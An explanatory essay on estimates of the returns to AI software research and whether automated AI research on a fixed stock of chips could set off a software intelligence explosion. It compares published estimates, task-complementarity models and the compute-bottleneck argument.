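Computer chess has the best data. In research that Epoch AI published in 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Its developers estimate how much each update adds to its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. The researchers converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have improved play as much. They measured research input by counting the tests that developers ran on proposed changes. They found an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.53 to 1.12.

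A test uses computing time as well as human thought. If developers ran more tests per idea as computing became cheaper, counting tests overstates the growth in research effort, and the true r is higher than estimated.

For four other fields, the team had only an average rate of efficiency growth over several years. They measured research input by the number of authors publishing relevant work, started with a broad range of plausible values for r, and updated that range on the single data point for each field. The median estimate of r was above 1 in all four fields, but none of the results was statistically significant. With so little data, the starting range strongly influences the result.

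In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used the same approach with counts of published papers. They estimated an r of 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. The language-model interval, from 1.07 to 3.21, is the only one in the table below that is entirely above 1.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, estimated r using evidence from several fields. One of their calculations covers algorithms in general. For problems with large datasets, the median class of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year. Programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by roughly 7% a year between 1970 and 2014. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4, which they advise treating especially cautiously. Close to half of the classes barely improved, so the median would fall sharply if the sample contained a few more such classes. From all their evidence, Eth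 and Davidson guessed that r was between 1 and 4. They lowered this range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which hardware stops growing.

Davidson and Thomas Houlden made more detailed corrections in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* and arrived at 1.2.

| Source | Field | Research input | r | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 (95%) |
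| Epoch AI | Computer vision (training compute) | Authors | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 (90%) |
| Epoch AI | Game-playing and similar AI (sample efficiency) | Authors | 1.6 | includes 1 |
| Epoch AI | Solvers for logic problems | Authors | 3.5 | includes 1 |
| Epoch AI | Linear programming, a method of optimisation | Authors | 1.1 | includes 1 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models (training compute) | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 (90%) |
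| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision (training compute) | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 (90%) |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | Various | none given | 1 to 4 (best guess) |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with corrections | Authors | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 (judgement) |
| Tadepalli | Language models (mainly inference compute) | Staff | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 (95%) |

These ten measurements are not all independent. Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's figure for computer vision, and Eth and Davidson rely heavily on the same research. Anson Ho worked on both the 2024 and the 2025 estimates.

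Returns to research seem to be higher in software than in the economy as a whole. Economists have estimated an r of 0.32 for the US economy, and Epoch AI's replication gave 0.25. Returns in computer hardware have been higher still. In an earlier report, Davidson put hardware's r at about 7 historically, and at about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though both figures may be somewhat too high.

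### What counts as research input?

The choice of input can change r as much as the choice of field. Dividing Tadepalli's efficiency growth of 0.92 log points by three different measures of research input gives:

| Research input | Growth (log points a year) | r |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 0.21 | 4.4 |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| Staff and compute at OpenAI, combined | 1.15 | 0.80 |

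The better staff count depends on where useful ideas come from. Transformers, for example, use *residual connections*, which carry a signal past a layer and add it back afterwards. The idea draws heavily on computer vision research, so a count of language-processing papers leaves out much of the work behind it. A count of OpenAI's staff also leaves out the academic research that OpenAI builds on. Staff and compute have probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies, so including universities would lower the growth of research input and raise r.

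Most academic papers contribute nothing to the leading models. Academics usually test their ideas in small training runs, and many of those ideas may not work in large ones. Counting every paper in computer vision would therefore overstate the research effort behind these models. Counts of people or papers also don't adjust for researchers' skill, and a field that expands quickly may hire less experienced people.

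The combined figure for staff and compute comes from Ho and Whitfill. OpenAI's 2024 budget included about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which makes compute 59% of the total. Counting only research staff, and including their shares in the company and a broader set of research costs, raises compute's share to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill took the average, 67%. If a company divides its budget well, each input's share of spending indicates how much a 1% increase in that input adds to research. OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, or 1.3 log points, so total research input grew by:

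0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

Ho and Whitfill divided the growth rate of training efficiency, 1.1 log points a year (about threefold), by this figure and got an r of 0.96. Dividing by staff growth alone would have given 1.29.

Even this broader measure leaves out data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Much of the measured efficiency gain may come from that data. If spending on it has grown faster than spending on staff and compute, 1.15 is too low and r is overstated.

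### Corrections for automated research on fixed chips

Human researchers produced all of these estimates' efficiency gains, and they had more chips every year. Davidson and Houlden start with Epoch AI's 1.4 for computer vision and make five corrections to get a value for automated researchers on a fixed stock of chips:

| Correction | Effect on r | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value for computer vision | | 1.4 |
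| Better models also do better research | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Training runs stop growing | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before full automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

When a lab's training becomes twice as efficient, it can train a more capable model. Davidson and Houlden estimate how many doublings in the number of researchers would be as useful as this improvement in the model. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden settle on 2.

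Without this guess, the same chain of corrections ends at 0.6 instead of 1.2. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that the guessed value is between roughly 1 and 2, so Davidson and Houlden's choice is at the top of the range. Ho and Whitfill add that r could be lower in a model that measured progress in intelligence. Greater intelligence may be extremely valuable in research, but intelligence itself has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute.

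Davidson and Houlden also estimate r excluding gains in capability. A fourfold gain in training efficiency makes a model of the same ability only two to four times cheaper to run, which lowers r from 1.4 to about 1. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 because other techniques, such as distillation, storing a model's parameters with fewer digits, and sending easy tasks to smaller models, cut running costs further. They conclude that r is fairly likely to exceed 1 even from efficiency alone. But this calculation omits the last three corrections in the table. If those corrections apply equally to running costs, they would reduce the range to about 0.3 to 0.6.

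The computer-vision figure covers only the efficiency of the main training run. Post-training improvements (later training, better prompts and better software around the model) can add to those gains, and Eth and Davidson thought these might raise r by up to a factor of two. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower factor, 1.45, because returns to post-training could diminish quickly if the underlying model stays the same. This correction counts the gains from post-training but not the researchers who worked on it, so it is too high if the number of those researchers has grown faster than the number of computer-vision authors.

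The published corrections differ most on compute for experiments. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by a quarter, while Ho and Whitfill would reduce it by two thirds. On Ho and Whitfill's figures, people account for only a third of research input, so if compute stops growing, doubling the number of researchers raises research input by a factor of only 1.26 (2^0.33). This correction leaves all their estimates of r below 1, reducing 0.96 to 0.32 and the estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63.

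Davidson and Houlden make a smaller correction because they think the most important experiments are about as large as the leading training runs. As a lab's compute grows, so do its training runs, so the number of these experiments it can run stays about the same. If they are right, researchers made their past gains without running more of the experiments that mattered most, and the historical r needs little correction. Davidson and Houlden add that post-training research depends less on large experiments.

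The dispute is mainly about whether past growth in compute helped researchers, and less about how important compute is in general. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of software progress to human or automated thinking, while Ho and Whitfill attribute a third. But even with a share of one half, counting all the past growth in OpenAI's compute as research input would lower r from 1.29 to about 0.5.

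Davidson and Houlden compare two studies of image recognition to estimate how much of the past gain in efficiency depended on larger training runs. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, which held the level of capability fixed, found a doubling time of 16 months. Adjusting for this difference means multiplying r by 9/16, which nearly halves it. The comparison is loose. OpenAI's data end in 2019 and Epoch AI's in 2022, so some of the difference may not be due to scale.

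Forethought's 2026 review of scale-dependent methods supports a similar correction for language models. With training runs fixed at 10¹⁸ operations, the doubling time rises from about 7 months to about 13. Halving r is therefore a reasonable middle estimate of the correction. The true correction could be much larger, since the 13-month figure depends almost entirely on the switch to Transformers. It could also be close to zero if a lab with far more chips finds more new methods.

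Davidson and Houlden expect returns to research effort (r) to fall as software approaches its limits, which they place about ten tenfold improvements away. They assume that r falls by 0.17 with each tenfold improvement and that three of these will occur by 2030, before AI takes over the research. They say the assumption could easily be very wrong in either direction.

Many estimates for language models assume that training efficiency improves about threefold a year. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho calls this too conservative for recent progress, a point he credits to Eth and Davidson. His best guess of tenfold a year would multiply r by 2.1 (ln 10/ln 3) if research input stayed the same. The ends of his 80% interval, twofold and fiftyfold a year, would multiply it by 0.6 and 3.6.

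Applying both this correction and the one for post-training would count the post-training gains twice, because the tenfold figure already includes them. It is also unclear how much of the recent acceleration came from greater efficiency. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up around the time that reasoning models appeared, although one of its four measures showed no acceleration. In the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning and gave their models more compute for each answer, so some of the improvement came from using more compute.

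Davidson and Houlden's range of 0.4 to 3.6 is their central value divided and multiplied by three. The range implies about a 60% chance that r is above 1 at the start of full automation.

### Above or below one?

In human research so far, with compute growing every year, r is probably above 1 if research input is measured in people or papers. Computer chess is the main exception. If compute also counts as an input, the estimate for language models falls to about 1.

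For fixed chips, the evidence does not place r on either side of 1. Davidson and Houlden's corrections lead to 1.2, but a different set of reasonable choices leads to a lower value. Starting from Ho and Whitfill's 0.96:

| Step | Effect | r |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and compute both count as research input | | 0.96 |
| Compute stops growing | ÷ 3 | 0.32 |
| Efficiency has grown tenfold a year, not threefold | × 2.1 | 0.67 |
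| Better models also do better research | × 2 | 1.3 |
| Training runs stop growing | × 9/16 | 0.75 |

If efficiency has grown only threefold a year, the final value is 0.36. If Davidson and Houlden are right that losing growth in compute reduces returns by only a quarter, the value in the table rises to about 1.7. These assumptions matter more than the statistical intervals around the original estimates, but there is little direct evidence for them.

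### The case for experiments

More historical data of the same kind would not settle the dispute. Staff, compute and spending on data have all grown together, so the record cannot show which of them produced the gains. Nor does it include any period in which leading labs kept improving their software while their compute stayed flat. Ho and Whitfill argue that existing data have already yielded most of what they can, and that controlled experiments are now the best way to make progress. They propose three kinds:

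- Train models with old and new algorithms on old and new data, to find out how much of the gain comes from data.
- Give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they improve the software.
- Test whether methods developed in small training runs still help in large ones.

The most direct evidence on the disagreement over experiment compute would come from giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets. Suppose similar teams work for the same length of time, and those with eight times the compute make progress twice as fast. Progress then rises as compute to the power of one third (8^(1/3) = 2), and a lab whose compute stopped growing would lose much less than if the power were two thirds. Random assignment matters because labs normally give the most compute to their best researchers and most promising projects, which makes compute look more useful than it is.

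To estimate r itself, an experiment would also have to measure how quickly ideas become harder to find. The teams would need to build on their own improvements over several rounds of research, so that the experimenters could compare the effort needed for the first doubling of efficiency with the effort needed for the next.

Patel and Han have already run an experiment of the first kind, comparing old and new recipes and datasets. A University of Chicago team, writing for Epoch AI, reviewed past advances and ran small tests to see whether methods carry over from small runs to large ones. It found that researchers had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the most important advances, which makes a software intelligence explosion harder to achieve.

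Ho and Whitfill accept that experiments have limits. Only a few companies can afford to test a method at the scale of today's largest training runs, and a good experiment can still mislead if the growth model used to interpret it is wrong. Others might prefer to study what stops AI from doing particular research tasks, such as its need for many examples or its difficulty in learning on the job, because a feedback loop cannot close until AI overcomes those obstacles.

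*An apple picking model for AI R and D* is more pessimistic about what experiments can show in the near term. Experiments run in the next year or two would use AI systems that probably cannot yet do all of the research themselves. These systems would make the improvements they can and then slow down, even if a later system that could do all of the research would keep accelerating. Sharply diminishing returns could therefore reflect the limits of current models rather than the difficulty of improving software. Repeating the experiment with each new generation of models would help to distinguish these explanations, because if the models' limits are the cause, the slowdown should come later as models improve.

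## Is greater efficiency enough if AI cannot do every research task?

Greater efficiency is not enough on its own, because the tasks that only people can do would eventually limit the speed of research. But progress could keep accelerating without AI mastering every task if the share of work that only people can do shrank fast enough. In October 2026, Tadepalli worked out how fast that share would have to shrink, using a model that separates two kinds of progress that the Jones model combines.

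### Two kinds of progress

The model divides AI research into many tasks, such as writing code, finding bugs and choosing what to try next. People can do all of them and AI can do some. In this model, *capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is the amount of useful work AI produces on those tasks per unit of inference compute. The number of human researchers and the stock of chips stay fixed.

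The tasks are *complements*, which means extra work on one is worth little without extra work on the others. If a lab writes code ten times as fast but finds bugs no faster, its research does not go ten times as fast.

Suppose that research consists of four tasks, needs equal work on each, and moves at the pace of the slowest. A lab has 100 researchers and enough chips to run AI that does the work of another 100. It divides people and AI among the tasks as well as it can:

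| | AI labour (in researchers) | Tasks AI can do | Work on each of those tasks | Work on each human-only task | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 0 | | 25 | 25 |
| Starting point | 100 | 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Efficiency rises tenfold | 1,000 | 2 | 500 | 50 | 50 |
| AI can do one more task | 100 | 3 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Both | 1,000 | 3 | 333 | 100 | 100 |

When only efficiency rises, AI does far more work on its two tasks, but the other two still depend on the same 100 people. Activities that do not become more productive end up limiting the whole, which economists call the Baumol effect.

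When only capability rises, the same amount of AI labour has to cover three tasks instead of two, which leaves 33 units for each. The lab has to send 50 researchers back to help with tasks AI can already do, and research goes no faster. When both rise, research goes twice as fast.

Real tasks are probably less rigidly linked. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. It is 0 in the example, where no substitution is possible. At 1 or above, human-only tasks would no longer limit research. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the tenfold rise in efficiency roughly doubles the pace of research, but even unlimited AI labour could not quite triple it. The extra task alone still brings no gain.

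### The two conditions

Research in the model can never exceed either of two limits. One is the total supply of labour, L + X, where L is human labour and X is AI labour. The other is the most that the lab could achieve if AI labour were unlimited and people worked only on what AI cannot do:

human limit = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do. In the four-task example, the human limit is twice what the researchers can do without AI when α is a half, and four times that when α is three quarters.

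Both limits have to keep rising, and fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Tadepalli measures each with a version of r:

- *Efficiency returns* are the number of times AI's efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once.
- *Capability returns* are the number of times the human limit doubles when cumulative research input doubles once.

Progress keeps accelerating only if both are above 1. The lower one eventually determines the outcome, however high the other is.

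The conditions follow from the Jones equation. Let A now stand for the general level of AI technology, and suppose that efficiency grows as A^η while the human-only share of tasks shrinks as A^(−μ). The growth rate of A is eventually proportional to A^(λη−β) if the supply of AI labour limits research, and to A^(λμ/(1−σ)−β) if human-only tasks limit it. The growth rate can keep rising only if both exponents are positive.

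AI never automates research completely in this model. The share of the work that only humans can do might fall from a half to a quarter to an eighth, with the same people concentrating on what remains. Chan and colleagues cite a similar result from a model that also includes hardware, where fast enough automation could cause an intelligence explosion even though some tasks remain hard to automate. If AI could do every task, humans would no longer be a limit, and efficiency returns above 1 would be enough.

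### Where better learning fits

Tadepalli uses "efficiency" to mean how well models use compute when they run, not how efficiently they learn during training. It rises when a new model does the same work as the last one with less inference compute, or does better work, such as writing better code, with the same amount. Eth and Davidson would call the second case a gain in capability, but in Tadepalli's model capability rises only when AI can do a task it could not do before.

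A better way to learn can therefore enter the model on either side, depending on how a lab uses it:

| Use of a better learning method | Effect in the model |
|---|---|
| Train a smaller model with the same abilities | Efficiency rises, because each copy takes less compute to run |
| Train a model that does its existing tasks better | Efficiency rises, because each copy does more useful work |
| Train a model that can do new tasks | Capability rises |
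| Train the same model with less compute | Neither rises, but the lab can use the spare chips to run more copies |

A single training run could do several of these at once. For example, a model that needed fewer examples might learn to find bugs in a lab's training code, which would raise capability, and to write that code more reliably, which would raise efficiency. There is no general rule for dividing the gain between the two, so a measured return to learning efficiency cannot be attributed entirely to either condition.

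Counting quality as efficiency also assumes that, within each task, enough weaker researchers can replace a better one, as in the Jones model. This is reasonable for writing routine tests, where many adequate pieces of work add up, but much less so for choosing research directions, where one excellent choice may be worth more than a thousand adequate ones. As Tadepalli acknowledges, the model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by AI with far better research judgement than any person.

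### From time horizons to capability

Tadepalli calculates efficiency returns of 1.07 by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of staff at AI companies. Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. The closest is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports how much of the company's research and development AI performs. It draws on 378 categories of work, but the company has published only the totals.

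Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizons, in four steps:

1. Treat the time a skilled person needs for a task as its difficulty, and assume that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer.
2. Estimate how working hours are spread over tasks of different lengths. In METR's collection of tasks, the share of hours in tasks longer than a given length falls by about 60% each time that length doubles. Each doubling of the time horizon therefore automates about 60% of the remaining human work.
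3. Multiply by the growth of the time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Count only the 46% of this growth that Whitfill and colleagues' figures attribute to software, because the chips are fixed.
4. Convert the result into growth of the human limit, and divide by the growth of research input.

In numbers:

capability returns = (1.31 × 0.458 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) = 3.45

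The 1.31 is the rate at which tasks become rarer as they get longer. Since 2^(−1.31) is about 0.4, about 40% of the work remains after each doubling of task length. The 0.458 is the share due to software, 1.93 is the growth of the time horizon in log points a year, 0.61 is σ, and 0.86 is the growth of staff. With these figures, each doubling of cumulative research input raises the human limit about 11-fold but makes AI only about 2.1 times as efficient.

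All of the inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations from plausible ranges:

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

The 49% is the share of draws from ranges chosen to span the published evidence, and Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. The evidence is noisy and describes past AI development. The figure also depends on the model, which includes no compute for experiments.

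The more robust finding is that efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws. Learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth met both conditions, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

The simulation draws the inputs independently, although a better learning method could speed up both kinds of progress together. Linking the two could raise the share of draws that meet both conditions, but to no more than 56%, because only 56% meet the efficiency condition.

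Tadepalli also draws a policy conclusion. In the model, lowering efficiency returns by about 6% from the central estimate would prevent an explosion, however fast capability improved. Slowing capability would make no long-run difference until capability returns fell below efficiency returns. But "efficiency" here includes doing existing tasks better, so a rule that covered only the cost of running models would miss part of it.

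### Are the estimates of task length good enough?

The figure of 3.45 looks comfortably above 1, but its 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Changing some of the inputs in the formula shows why:

| Change | Capability returns |
|---|---|
| None | 3.45 |
| Time horizon doubles every 196 days, as it did on average from 2019 to 2025 | 2.3 |
| Task lengths fitted to tasks over two hours, not four | 1.9 |
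| Task lengths fitted to tasks over one hour | 1.4 |
| No substitution between tasks (σ = 0) | 1.3 |
| Tasks over one hour and no substitution | 0.5 |

No single change takes the result below 1, but two together can. The evidence on task lengths is also limited. Tadepalli started with 96 tasks that METR had paid skilled people to complete, and only 15 took more than four hours. METR built its collection to test AI models, so the mix of lengths reflects METR's choices, not how AI researchers spend their time.

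The longest of the 96 tasks took 18.5 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a report from June 2026, cites METR's finding that the model Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Leading models had thus almost reached the length of the longest tasks in the data. Most of the work left for people consists of longer tasks, including research projects that take weeks or months, and for those the calculation extrapolates the trend beyond the data.

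A task's length is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally outperform people on optimisation problems, even when people have 8 to 40 hours, but solve few complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers complete in hours or days. An AI with a time horizon of 16 hours therefore cannot necessarily do every shorter research task, and the tasks it fails could limit research for longer than the calculation implies.

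Anthropic's totals allow a rough check. Chan and colleagues report that AI carried out 1% of Anthropic's research and development on its own, with only broad human supervision, in March 2026 and 26% in August. The share that AI did not do on its own fell from 99% to 74%, a rate of about 0.7 log points a year, compared with the 2.5 implied by Tadepalli's figures (1.31 × 1.93). With Anthropic's rate in the formula, capability returns would be about 0.95, just below the threshold.

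That comparison could easily be too pessimistic. Some of the remaining 74% is probably work that AI can do under closer supervision, and staff take time to hand over tasks. However, part of the rise may come from staff handing over tasks that earlier models could already do. Five months of data from one company cannot settle the question, but they are a reason to be less confident that the capability condition holds than the 3.45 figure alone would justify.

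### What if some tasks never yield?

Tadepalli assumes that capability and efficiency each respond to better technology at a constant rate. For capability, this means the share of tasks that only humans can do keeps shrinking by the same proportion with each advance and never stops at a minimum. Chan and colleagues note that there are no empirical data on which tasks are likely to stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

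If 5% of research work remains beyond AI however much it improves, the limit set by human work stops rising and acceleration must eventually end. The height of that limit depends on σ, which measures how easily tasks can substitute for each other. If they cannot substitute at all, research can reach 20 times what people achieve alone. With σ at 0.61, it can reach about 2,200 times. If parallel work wastes some effort, with λ at 0.6, progress at those limits would be about 6 times and 100 times as fast, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

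Depending on σ, a small share of research tasks that AI cannot do could thus stop an explosion early or hardly affect its first years. Nobody has estimated σ for AI research. Tadepalli takes a value of 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of automation, but models of this kind rely on evidence about how capital and labour substitute for each other across whole economies, which is weak support for a number that affects the result so much.

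The assumption of constant efficiency gains has a similar weakness, because the gains must shrink as software approaches the limits of the chips it runs on.

### Growth spurts

Uneven automation can also produce a temporary acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt" and consider it a likely result of AI being better at improving some parts of model training than others.

Suppose a training run uses half its compute on each of two necessary processes, and AI can improve only the second. Making the second process ten times as efficient cuts the total compute from 100 units to 55, a gain of 1.8 times. Making it a hundred times as efficient cuts the total only to 50.5, and the overall gain can never reach twofold. At first, each improvement in the second process helps produce better AI, which then finds further improvements. This feedback weakens as the second process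 becomes a smaller part of the total compute, and progress stalls unless AI also starts to improve the first.

A spurt can also end because the part that AI improves has limited room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a *kernel*, a small program that does a basic calculation on a chip. If a kernel runs at 50% efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still improve much more.

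Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little time or compute. A lab can test a faster kernel in minutes by comparing its output and running time with the old one's, but a new architecture may need a series of expensive training runs to show whether it is better. They base this expectation on general reasoning and call for data on which kinds of algorithms AI is helping most.

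One of their examples of work that is easy to check is making trained models run more efficiently, which is also the kind of progress likely to be the bottleneck in Tadepalli's model. AI could therefore push efficiency returns above 1 temporarily by working quickly through improvements that are easy to test.

Such a period would be easy to mistake for the start of an explosion. If a lab doubled the speed of its kernels in one month, the annualized rate would be 4,096-fold, but kernels that started at 50% efficiency would have no room left to improve. Records of where the gains came from would help distinguish the two. Repeated gains in architectures and training methods would be better evidence of lasting acceleration than a burst of faster kernels.

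## Do experiments and training runs make compute a limit again?

Experiments and training runs do make compute a limit again, but nobody has measured how tight the limit is. The general fixed-compute argument fails because a better learning method raises effective compute without new chips. A stronger version is based on the need for experiments. Researchers find better methods by proposing changes, training models to test them, and keeping the few that work. These tests use *experiment compute*, the operations spent trying out research ideas rather than on final training runs. If a lab's stock of chips is fixed, a million automated researchers have to share the experiment compute that a few hundred people use today.

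Tom Davidson of Forethought doubts that this objection succeeds, but he explains why it is serious. Good planning can get more out of each experiment, but only up to a point. After that, each advance takes more experiments than the last because ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows.

### How much compute goes to experiments

AI companies spend most of their research compute on work other than the final training of the models they release. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million, or 10%, went to the final training runs of released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs took 12% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai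 and 23% at MiniMax.

The other 90% includes generating synthetic data and training models that were never released, as well as running experiments. These are also shares of spending, and experiments probably account for a smaller share of operations, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do while jobs fail or wait for someone to debug them. The spending shows that labs find experiments worth the price, but they might manage with fewer if they had far more researchers.

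Automated researchers also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If the number of chips is fixed, increasing that share leaves less compute for experiments.

### Can more thought replace experiments?

The strength of the objection depends on how well extra research labour can make up for missing compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measured how easily one research task could replace another in Tadepalli's model. Here it applies to labour and experiment compute, and the usual formula is:

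F = (a × E^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

F is research effort, E is experiment compute, L is research labour (human or AI), and a is the weight on compute. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are *substitutes*, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, which makes ρ negative, they are *complements*, and a fixed E caps F however large L becomes.

Suppose E and L both equal 1 at today's levels and have equal weight (a = ½), and ρ is −0.2. As labour grows, L^−0.2 shrinks towards zero, leaving only the compute term, so F approaches a ceiling of (½)^(1/−0.2) = 2⁵ = 32. Davidson treats F as the pace of software progress, so in this case an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could raise that pace to at most about 30 times today's.

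| Research labour, compared with today | Pace if σ = 1 (ρ = 0) | Pace if σ = 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | Pace if σ = 0.71 (ρ = −0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1 million times | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

The value of −0.4 comes from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing. Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100.

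Even with a ceiling on the speedup, efficiency can rise a lot before harder ideas slow progress to today's pace. If β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 0.3, progress that starts at 32 times today's pace slows to today's pace only after efficiency has risen about 100,000-fold. With a ceiling of 5.7 times today's pace, that happens after a rise of about 320-fold. If β is 0.75, the corresponding rises are only 100-fold and 10-fold. Researchers at Epoch AI used the manufacturing figure to argue that a software-only acceleration would end before efficiency had risen even tenfold.

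Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what σ implies for acceleration that never runs out. In terms of r, the returns to software research, their conditions for a fixed amount of experiment compute are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for lasting acceleration |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r above 1 |
| σ exactly 1 | r × labour's share of research input above 1 |
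| σ below 1 | Ideas must get easier to find, not harder |

Ho and Whitfill's correction is based on the middle condition. It divides r by three because labour makes up a third of research input. The last condition is very unlikely to hold. If it did, a constant number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without help from AI.

### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company buys the cheapest mix of staff and compute that gets its research done. In that case:

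ln(compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. If σ is 0, the company keeps the same amount of compute per employee. If σ is 1, it doubles that amount, and if σ is 2.58, it multiplies it by six.

The data involved a lot of guesswork. Headcounts came from a commercial database that does not separate researchers from other staff. Wages came from financial statements where available, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. Compute prices were rental rates for the chips each company was probably using. Spending on research compute was assumed to be a third of spending on training for every company in every year, based on a single report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

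With 27 yearly observations, this first specification gave a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. The second specification replaced compute with the number of *near-frontier experiments* a company can run, those large enough to be informative about its biggest models. That number is proportional to research compute divided by the training compute of those models. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

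The specifications give different results because compute became much cheaper while near-frontier experiments became much more expensive. As the price of a computing operation fell relative to wages, companies bought far more operations per employee, as we would expect if compute could replace staff. But training runs grew so quickly that the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments instead of switching to staff, as we would expect if staff could not replace experiments.

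| Data used | σ, labour and compute | σ, labour and near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated another way | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but the results in the first column vary more than that suggests. A σ of 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold, although with equal weights it would still allow progress to become about 300 times as fast.

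The second column has a different weakness, because its result depends on an assumption about the number of near-frontier experiments, which is the quantity it is supposed to explain. In the data, research compute is always a third of training compute, so this number never changes. If companies in fact ran fewer near-frontier experiments as the experiments became more expensive, the true σ is higher.

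Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two specifications. The first has somewhat better data, but if it were correct, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, and it changed it completely. They conclude that a software intelligence explosion is plausible if small experiments can stand in for large ones, and that compute may remain a bottleneck if progress depends on experiments at the frontier. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

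### Do better methods make experiments cheaper?

A lab with a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency doubles, the lab can test ideas on models of the same ability with half the compute, and so run twice as many experiments. Davidson thinks this removes the basis of the objection, which assumed that the number of experiments was fixed. If experiments and research labour both double, F doubles whatever the value of σ, and the condition for acceleration is again that r is above 1.

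That only works if the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as the compute needed for thinking. Automated researchers think by running trained models, while many experiments involve training new ones. Distillation, for example, reduces the compute needed to run each copy of a researcher but not the compute needed to test a new architecture. When σ is below 1, the input that grows more slowly eventually limits how fast research progresses. If the number of experiments grew only half as fast in percentage terms as efficiency, r would have to be above 2.

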